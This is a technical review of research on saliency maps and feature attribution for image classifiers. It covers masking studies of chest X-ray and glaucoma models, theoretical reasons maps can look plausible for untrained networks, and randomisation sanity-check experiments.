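In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained new networks on masked images, tested networks that had learned from whole images, and asked a doctor to read the same kinds of images. Their study builds partly on *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024), in which COVID-19 classifiers could still tell healthy from unhealthy X-rays that didn't show the lungs, especially if the networks had no previous training on a related task.

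Sourget and colleagues chose PadChest, a Spanish collection that researchers have studied less than its American counterparts. After removing side views, unclear labels and images without a reliable lung outline, they had 93,203 X-rays. They looked at five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), air between the lung and the chest wall (pneumothorax), and fluid in the same space (effusion). They prepared five versions of every image:

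- the whole X-ray
- the X-ray with the lungs cut out along their outline
- the X-ray with a rectangle around the lungs removed
- only the lungs
- only the rectangle

For each version, they trained five copies of DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on different parts of the data and tested every network on all five versions.

Every version performed well when the training and test images had the same masking. For effusion, the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, including those of networks trained on images without lungs. The lowest AUC without the rectangle was 0.74, for pneumonia. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple model on only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. It reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the lung-free images contained more information about the diagnosis than these three facts.

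The networks trained on whole images are more important, because they resemble what a developer would release. For all five conditions, they did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. On the lungs alone, their AUCs for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were close to chance or below it. The unfamiliar sharp edges of the cut-outs may partly explain this failure, as performance improved greatly when the networks were given the whole rectangle. But unfamiliarity can't explain why they did well on images with lung-shaped holes. When the researchers enlarged the holes step by step, the biggest drop for most conditions came only when the mask covered most of the image, and the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until nothing was visible.

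Sourget and colleagues expected shortcuts to be less useful at another hospital, and tested the networks on 22,004 X-rays from the American collection ChestX-ray14. The networks trained on images without the lungs dropped to AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63. But those trained on the lungs alone scored little better, at 0.53 to 0.60, so shortcuts outside the lungs can't explain the drop. The networks trained on whole images did best for most conditions, with an AUC of 0.72 for both effusion and an enlarged heart.

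The researchers then made SHAP maps of the X-rays. One map for an enlarged heart highlighted the patient's pacemaker. People with an enlarged heart are more likely to have a pacemaker, but the device doesn't enlarge the heart. On the X-ray of a patient without a pacemaker, the map highlighted the heart, as a cardiologist would hope. Both maps may well be faithful, since a network can use both the heart and the pacemaker. A paper that printed only the second map would look like the three COVID-19 papers above. On images without lungs, the maps highlighted areas at the edge for no reason the researchers could see. The researchers add that SHAP might miss a cue that is everywhere in an image, such as scanner noise.

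### Signs of disease outside the mask

Some signs of these diseases lie outside the lungs, or at least outside the mask. Cutting out the lungs along their outline leaves the heart in the image, so a network can still legitimately recognise an enlarged heart. The fluid of an effusion collects around the lung, and some of it may remain visible at the edge of the hole. The figure of 0.85 for effusion is therefore weaker evidence against the network than it seems.

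Sourget and colleagues anticipated this, which is one reason they also removed the whole rectangle. They showed a radiology resident with five years of experience 75 test images, three for each combination of condition and masking. The lung-free images contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images missing only the lungs themselves, and one was an enlarged heart.

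This makes it unlikely that the pictures still contained obvious signs of disease. It doesn't prove that they contained none, because a network may detect real signs too faint for a person to see. The test also had only one reader, who found the whole X-rays difficult too. This was partly because he didn't know the direction of the beam, which changes how large the heart appears.

The objection is weakest for pneumonia, which is an infection of the lung tissue itself. Fluid at the edge of a hole does not easily explain an AUC of 0.74 without the rectangle, or why the whole-image networks did better than chance when almost all of the picture was black. PadChest therefore very probably contains shortcuts for pneumonia, and networks trained in the ordinary way respond to them. The shortcuts have not been identified. Sourget and colleagues describe masking as a way to assess the risk of shortcut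 learning, and want further analysis before anyone concludes that shortcut learning is present or absent.

### A model that passes the masking test

The second half of the study shows that the opposite result isn't conclusive either. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, taken with three cameras. The task was to recognise glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. When the training and test images were masked in the same way, the results looked as they should.

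| Visible part of the eye | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

A developer might have stopped testing after finding that the networks needed the disc. Sourget and colleagues suspected that the networks might be using the disc's size, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Doctors look at the proportions inside the disc, such as the width of the pale cup at its centre relative to the whole disc. To test their suspicion, they enlarged the mask for one class of images and left the other unchanged. Even with the smallest enlargement, the networks trained on the disc alone separated the two classes perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0.

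This shows only that those networks respond to the size of the cut-out, and a network trained on whole photographs has no cut-out to measure. But that network might still use the disc's size rather than its proportions, and neither masking nor a map can show which it uses. The SHAP map highlighted the disc, which is the right place in either case. It also highlighted the border of the photograph, where the three cameras leave different traces.

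### One network with two kinds of map

Whether a map looks plausible can also depend on the attribution method. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published COVID-19 detectors on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospital centres. Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90, but the best retrained network, an Xception model, reached 0.75 on held-out British images, 0.78 on 11,204 X-rays from a separate hospital trust in Leeds, and 0.71 on 852 X-rays from Granada.

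Harkness and colleagues examined this network's correct COVID-19 predictions with two methods. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted medically relevant areas, mostly the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A more detailed gradient map highlighted similar areas, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes, implanted ports and writing on the image. Grad-CAM alone, the only method Okolo and colleagues used, would have produced a similarly reassuring figure. The detailed map may be a false alarm, because gradient methods can highlight a conspicuous object that the network doesn't rely on. Harkness and colleagues say only that the map possibly reflects shortcuts.

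The researchers also retrained the best three networks on images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. The retrained networks did slightly worse on the Leeds X-rays. The researchers think this is because cropping removed some shortcuts, which is plausible, but it may also have removed useful context. Cropping did not remove every possible shortcut, because tubes and wires inside the chest area stayed in the images and the maps still highlighted them. The cropped version of the Xception network also made more errors on a group of patients that included other kinds of pneumonia (51%, against 40% for the original).

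Harkness and colleagues suspect that the network used the edge of the heart to identify whether an X-ray was taken from the front or from behind, although the highlighted heart on a Grad-CAM map looks like attention to anatomy. Hospitals usually take chest X-rays from behind, but they take them from the front when a patient is too ill to stand in the right position, which changes the heart's outline. In the training data, 83% of the COVID-19 images were taken from the front, compared with 65% of the negatives. The network also raised more false alarms on these frontal images.

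## Theory: why a map can look right whatever the model has learned

Nobody knows exactly what the networks in the COVID-19 papers learned, so it is hard to tell how much of their maps came from training. In a very simple network, one can calculate the map by hand and see how much of it comes from the image or the attribution method instead. Such calculations show several ways a wrongly trained or even untrained model can produce a plausible map.

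### Edges from a random filter

Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter. The network slides the filter over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

The nine weights $w_{km}$ are random numbers, so the network has learned nothing. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active, and 0 if the ReLU has switched it off. Changing one pixel affects only the nine units whose filter covers it, and only the active ones pass the change on to the output. The gradient is therefore

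$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}$$

The weights are the same everywhere, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area these units all receive the same input, so they are either all active or all inactive, and the gradient is constant. Near an edge only some are active, so the gradient takes other values, and the map shows the edge on an even background.

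A single row of pixels illustrates this. Suppose the brightness drops from 8 to 2 in the middle of the row, and the random filter has weights of 1 for the left neighbour, 1 for the pixel itself and −3 for the right neighbour. In the bright part the filter gives 8 + 8 − 24 = −8, and in the dark part 2 + 2 − 6 = −2, so the ReLU sets these units to zero. Only the two units at the edge are active, with values of 10 and 4.

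| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit active | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The map is blank except around the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges. The same filter misses an edge that goes from dark to bright because all its units stay off there, so a network needs several filters to trace a whole outline.

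Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that "perhaps" something similar happens in networks with many layers. They are right to be cautious, because every active unit in their network adds to the output, while in a real network some units count for a class and others against it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that the gradient map approaches pure noise when there are many random filters and the weights above them are also random. So the derivation by Adebayo and colleagues explains how a convolution can produce outlines without any training, but it does not show that the gradient maps of deep networks are mere outlines.

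### Maps that resemble the output of an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It needs no model or training data, so its output can't explain any prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps of an Inception network for the same photographs. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The researchers then blacked out everything in a photograph except the edges and computed the maps again. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones.

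Clark and colleagues made a similar comparison with the Laplace filter, which measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. They trained networks on three versions of the same photographs to distinguish cats from dogs. The maps from five attribution methods resembled the filter's output whichever version the network had learned from.

An edge detector applied to a photograph of a dog traces the dog. Someone who believes the result is an explanation will see ears and a muzzle and take them as good reasons for the label "dog". Adebayo and colleagues warn of this kind of confirmation bias.

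The resemblance alone doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, because a network might rely on outlines. This defence is weak for guided backpropagation and related methods. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which networks relied more on texture than on shape, and classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Yet these methods highlight contours.

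### Multiplying the gradient by the image

Gradient times input can show the object even when the gradient is noise. For example, a row of five pixels from a handwritten digit might have brightness 0, 0, 9, 9, 0 and a random gradient of 0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2, 0.7. Multiplying them pixel by pixel gives 0, 0, 4.5, −1.8, 0. Any other random gradient would also give zeros in the background and, almost certainly, nonzero values on the stroke. The signs and sizes change from one gradient to the next, but a reader still sees the digit, especially if the software draws absolute values.

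Integrated gradients behaves in the same way, which is easiest to see for a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The gradient is $w$ at every point on the path from the baseline to the image, so the integral is simply $w$:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

Adebayo and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives half this value. The attributions have to add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, which is $w \cdot (x - \bar{x})$, and the paper's values would add up to only half of that. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion. With random weights and a black baseline, the gradient map of a linear model is white noise, whereas integrated gradients returns a noisy version of the input image.

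The individual numbers in such a map are correct. In a linear model, $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score compared with the baseline. But the recognisable shape comes from the image, while the information about the model is in the signs and relative sizes of these numbers. The effect is strongest for images with a black background, such as handwritten digits, and weaker for photographs in which few pixels are close to zero.

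The product also depends on how the computer stores the image. If 0 stands for white instead of black, a dark object on a white background becomes visible in the product and a white object disappears, even if the developer adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions stay the same. Clark and colleagues confirmed experimentally that brightness encoding affects the maps.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

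Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back to the input. Nie and colleagues worked out what this does in a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, followed by a layer of random weights that produces the class scores. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, $w_i$ a filter, and $v_i$ the weight that connects this filter to the class score at that place. The patch receives these contributions:

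$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} v_i\, w_i \qquad\qquad \text{guided: } \sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i$$

Both sums include only active filters, those with $w_i \cdot y > 0$. In the gradient, terms with positive and negative $v_i$ tend to cancel, leaving noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the terms with positive $v_i$, so it adds up filters that all point roughly in the direction of the patch $y$. Their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel because they are equally likely to point in opposite directions. With enough filters, the sum points almost exactly along $y$. The method therefore redraws each patch, and together the patches form the original image.

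This also works with patches of only two pixels. Suppose the filters are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the network has two copies of each, one with $v = 1$ and one with $v = -1$. For the patch (1, 1), the active filters are the two copies of (1, 0) and the two copies of (0, 1). The gradient is (0, 0) because the copies cancel. Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative weight and returns (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is the patch. For the patch (1, −1) it returns (1, −1). Flipping the signs of all the $v_i$, as might happen for a different class, doesn't change these results.

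This requires a realistic number of filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, are enough for a fairly accurate copy. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters redrew a cat better than a random network with 70,000 hidden units and no local filters. Small filters help because each patch has fewer numbers to recover.

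A trained network's filters respond to certain patterns, such as edges, and not to patches without them, so guided backpropagation returns the image with less of its background. This looks more like an explanation than the full copy does, but it hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a panda so that a trained VGG-16 network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

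The theorem covers only random networks. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues rely on experiments and an approximation based on the weights they observed in VGG-16. In their analysis, the model still has some influence on the map, because the trained filters determine which patches survive. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps of this type represent the input information that the network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input. It also notes that such methods have detected shortcuts. If this interpretation is right, the maps may still help someone looking for a suspicious object, but they provide little information about which class the object supports.

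### How relevance propagation can lose the upper layers

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation have a related problem for a different reason. The version that Sixt and colleagues analysed most closely distributes each neuron's relevance only among the neurons that contributed positively to it. Each step down a layer therefore multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix with no negative entries.

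Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. An explanation of the class "cat" starts with all the relevance on the left neuron, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the right.

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" (left, right) | Relevance for "dog" (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
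| 1 | 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% |
| 3 | 50.4%, 49.6% | 49.6%, 50.4% |

After three layers the two explanations are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. The product of more and more non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, $C = c\,\gamma^{\top}$. Multiplying it by any starting vector $v$ gives $Cv = (\gamma^{\top} v)\,c$, which always has the direction of $c$. The upper layers can then change only the map's overall strength, which most software rescales anyway before drawing the map.

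The last layers determine which class the network predicts, so an error confined to those layers could change its predictions without changing the map.

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on a photograph of a cat and a dog. In a VGG-16 network, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 images, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They suggest that few people had noticed the problem because standard test images contain only one kind of object, and because it is easy to blame the network for an unreasonable map.

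The proof doesn't apply to the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, or to the basic rule of relevance propagation, which allows negative relevance. Like the methods the proof covers, DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, changes the rules of backpropagation. But it keeps the information because it lets positive and negative contributions mix. In convolutional layers with small filters, the loss of information is partly local, so the upper layers can still make one region of the map brighter than another but can't change the details within it.

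Researchers used relevance propagation to discover that a classifier relied on the copyright tag on the horse pictures. This is not a counterexample to the theory, because the classifier used Fisher vectors and was not a deep network.

### A map shows where, but not what

Even a map that depends on the class may not show why the model made its prediction. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. The maps for the correct class and an absurd one can therefore look alike. If both highlight a dog's face, the reader can't tell from them why the face should count as evidence for either class. The cat and the spaniel show the same problem, though in that case the method itself was at fault.

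A better attribution method would not help detect some labelling errors. Suppose a developer accidentally swaps the labels "dog" and "bird" throughout the training set. Training can then produce the same network as before, except that the names of two outputs are swapped. This network labels dogs as birds, and its map for "bird" is identical to the correctly trained network's map for "dog" for the same image. No method that computes the map from the network and the image can reveal the swap, because the calculation does not use the class names.

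The argument holds exactly only when every label is swapped. If annotators mislabel just some of the dogs, the network changes and its maps may change too, but a reader might not notice.

### Important inputs that say nothing about the answer

A sound model can also produce an odd map, and for a good reason. Suppose a sensor records a signal $y$, which is 1 or −1, but also picks up a disturbance $d$, such as a heartbeat. A second sensor records only the disturbance:

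$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The rule $x_1 - x_2 = y$ is always right. It gives both sensors equally large weights, although $x_2$ contains no information about $y$. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it helps the model remove noise from another input.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn brain researchers against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. In a second example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one, although its own correlation with the class is only 0.04, against 0.83 for the informative channel. The two channels combined have a correlation of 0.92 with the class. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

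Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what happens in general for two inputs with normally distributed noise. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights of the best possible classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor gets a nonzero weight whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. For a linear model, the gradient map consists of these weights, LIME approximately reproduces them, and SHAP and integrated gradients multiply them by the input or its difference from a baseline. All four therefore give importance to the suppressor when $c$ is not zero. Pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness that removes inputs and measures how much the predictions get worse, also gives it importance.

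A few measures, which use the statistics of the training data as well as the model, give the suppressor exactly zero. Haufe and colleagues propose calculating the covariance of each input with the model's output. In the example with two sensors, the output is $y$, so the covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, assuming that $y$ is independent of $d$ and its two values are equally common.

Whether the other methods are wrong depends on what the reader wants to know. The model does rely on $x_2$, so a faithful map should show it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that $x_2$ predicts the label. Wilming and colleagues propose counting an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, but this definition can exclude inputs that are informative only in combination. For example, if two switches control the same lamp and people flip them at random, knowing the position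 of one switch doesn't help you tell whether the lamp is on, but knowing both tells you for certain.

Suppressors make shortcuts harder for a developer to find because the two look the same on a map. Clark and colleagues give the example of a translucent watermark that covers part of an animal. If the watermark appears equally often on cats and dogs, the best possible network may use it to work out what the animal looks like underneath. If it appears mostly on dogs, the network may use it as a shortcut. The watermark can be bright on the map in both cases.

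Erasing the suspicious input doesn't by itself show whether the model uses it as a shortcut either. In the two-sensor example, take $y = -1$ and $d = 5$, so that $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 5$. The model correctly outputs −1. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output to 4 and flips the prediction, as it would if $x_2$ were a shortcut. The developer also needs to check whether the input predicts the label by itself, for instance by counting how often the watermark appears in each class.

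These results come from linear models with two inputs, and real suppressors are rarely completely independent of the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem in simulated data with more inputs, but says the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

### What no rule for reading a map can guarantee

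*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

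Suppose a developer wants to know whether changing a watermark's brightness by up to 0.1 affects a model's output. The brightness is 1 in her image and 0 in the baseline. The table shows three invented models whose outputs change linearly between the given points.

| Output at brightness | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | Attribution | Affected by small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
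| Model B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Model C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |

With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, whatever the model outputs in between. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution although they behave quite differently near the image, while A and C get different attributions although they behave identically there.

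Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such models exist for every attribution value and every kind of behaviour near the image. Their theorem makes two main assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the developer cares about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain simple functions made of straight pieces, like those in the table. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

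It follows that no rule for reading the attribution can be reliable for all models. Let the sensitivity be the chance that the rule flags a model that responds to the watermark, and the specificity the chance that it clears a model that doesn't, each for the least favourable model. If the rule flags an attribution of 0 with probability $p$, it flags both A and B with probability $p$. The sensitivity is then at most $p$ and the specificity at most $1 - p$, so

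$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss would do as well. People can also deliberately build biased models whose explanations show no sign of the bias, as Sixt and colleagues mention in their survey of earlier work.

However, 0 is the right attribution for model B if the question is whether erasing the watermark would change the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as a general pattern and argues that attribution methods fail because they are used for questions they were not designed to answer. But with several inputs, an attribution can be wrong even for the question about erasing. In the example where the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes nothing to the 3, even though setting it to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

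The theorem describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could identify the inputs a network was sensitive to. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also performed close to chance on the three image datasets.

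The image experiments are weaker evidence against the maps than they seem, because they tested single pixels. A network's response to a small change in one pixel can differ from its response to a watermark that covers hundreds of pixels, so a map could rank pixels poorly and still show the right region.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two inputs carry almost the same information, equally good models can rely on either, so a ranking that is faithful to each model may change when the developer retrains the model.

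Bilodeau and colleagues are also clear about what remains possible. For linear models, all the common methods recover the model's behaviour correctly. The gradient reliably shows the effect of sufficiently small changes, because that is what it measures. For larger changes, a developer can simply run the model many times with different values of the suspicious input. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, and she wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$, then $n$ runs with random values never flag an insensitive model, and they catch a sensitive one with probability

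$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

For a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this is impractical for a whole photograph. A developer can instead change an entire region at once, as the researchers did when they erased the copyright tag from the horse pictures, but she has to know which region to try.

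## Experiments that break the model and check whether the map changes

A researcher can break a network on purpose and compare its saliency maps from before and after. If the maps stay the same, a developer couldn't have used them to detect the damage. Such experiments can show how often the maps of real networks hide damage, which proofs about random filters and worst cases can't. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, introduced two of these experiments, now called randomisation tests. One scrambles the network's weights, and the other scrambles its training labels.

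### Scrambling the weights

The researchers computed a map for a trained network, replaced some of its weights with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. In the cascading version, they started with the top layer, which produces the class scores, and worked down to the input until they had replaced all the trained weights. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

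For photographs, they used Inception v3, a large network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and scrambled it in 17 steps. They also trained two small networks, one with convolutional layers and one without. Each was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which has pictures of clothes in the same format. Both small networks were right about 99% of the time on MNIST.

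The researchers compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it with the signs of the pixel values and again with absolute values, where a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it. For the photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM) and a measure that compares the directions of edges. All four measures were close to zero when they compared real maps with random noise.

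The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the researchers scrambled the network's layers. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same no matter how many layers they scrambled, and almost the same when they scrambled any single layer. In one example, an Inception v4 network was trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map looked virtually the same when all its weights were random.

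Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

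Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but its result on the Inception network is less clear. Its SSIM there stayed among the highest, along with that of the two methods that fail. This may be because Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, and SSIM compares small windows, in which one smooth patch looks much like another.

### A network trained on random labels

The second test produces a better example of a wrongly trained model than the first, because a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7 and the next 0 labelled 3. They then trained networks to give the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. These labels had nothing to do with the digits, so the networks could only memorise the images, and they did no better than guessing on new ones.

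The researchers then computed maps of the same test images for these networks and for properly trained ones. They ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

| Method | Weights scrambled from the top down | Labels shuffled before training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Highlights become more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map changes, but most of the digit still counts in favour of the class |
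| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Shape remains, signs change | Shape remains, signs change |

With three of these methods, a developer who asked why the network had classified an image as a 0 would see a neatly traced 0, even though the network had not learned to recognise 0s. Adebayo and colleagues think that an analyst could well mistake such maps from gradient times input or integrated gradients for legitimate ones. Judging by the published examples, a worthless network is then about as likely as a sound one to produce a plausible map, so by Bayes' theorem, seeing such a map hardly changes the odds that the network is sound.

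A map that traces the digit may be faithful to the model. Everything in an MNIST image except the strokes is black, so a network that memorises the images has to use the strokes, just as a correctly trained one does. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an attribution method that ignores the model from one that correctly shows which pixels the model uses. In either case, the developer would see the right evidence highlighted and still have a useless model. Detecting this particular network doesn't require a map, though, because its poor test score reveals the problem immediately.

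### Subtler faults and unfamiliar images

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues tested more realistic faults. To imitate a bug that overwrites trained weights, they repeated the cascading test on VGG-16, a standard network trained on ImageNet, with more attribution methods. The maps from guided backpropagation, several related methods and one preset of layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. This fits the proof by Sixt and colleagues that some of these methods lose information from the upper layers as they work back toward the input.

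They also tested images from outside the training distribution. They computed maps of clothes pictures from Fashion MNIST for a network trained on clothes and for three others, trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. These three may have been well trained for their own tasks, but they were the wrong networks for this one. The table gives the average similarity between their maps and those of the clothes network over 190 images, with SSIM first and the rank correlation second.

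| Network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on digits | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.46 / −0.01 |
| Trained on birds and dogs | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.72 / 0.18 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 | 0.80 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.01 |

Many of these maps are fairly similar by SSIM, but most show no rank correlation. A developer looking at the map of a shirt would have trouble noticing that it came from a network trained only on digits.

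To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after flipping the labels of 10% of the training images. Its accuracy on the test images was 88%, compared with 94% for a network trained on clean labels. For the training images with flipped labels, they compared this network's maps with those from a network trained on the same images with correct labels. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the explanation method. They concluded that the maps might be ineffective for finding mislabelled images.

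At an SSIM of 0.99, a reader would certainly notice little difference between the maps. Scores at the lower end of the range are weaker evidence that the maps look alike, since gradient maps of clothes reached 0.70 with unrelated pixel rankings. Some of the similarity may also be appropriate, because the network may not have learned all the wrong labels. It was right on 93.2% of the training images. If that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network had learned at least 32% of the flipped labels, but it may still have classified the remaining dogs as dogs. The map ought to look the same for an image whose wrong label the network did not learn. If the network did learn the wrong label, a similar map is a failure from the developer's point of view, even if it is faithful to the network.

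### Signs and black pixels

The dispute about these tests began before the 2018 paper appeared. The workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had reported that networks with random weights produce explanations visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this result to two choices in the analysis. Both had worked on integrated gradients, and their reply covers only that method on MNIST.

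One choice was to compare pixels that could not differ. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so the two maps agree on most pixels from the start. Suppose that a share $k$ of the pixels is black, and that two maps have unrelated positive values everywhere else. For a large image, the expected rank correlation is

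$$\rho = \frac{3k}{3k + (1-k)^2}$$

This is 0.86 if half the pixels are black and 0.98 if 80% are. Two unrelated maps therefore look almost identical by this measure.

The other choice was to take absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as they scrambled the network. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, it fell sharply as soon as the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. To explain the remaining correlation, they multiplied the images by random numbers. Two such products have an average correlation of 0.424, because both contain the image's brightness. They also drew positive and negative pixels separately, and parts of an 8 visibly changed sign as they scrambled more of the network.

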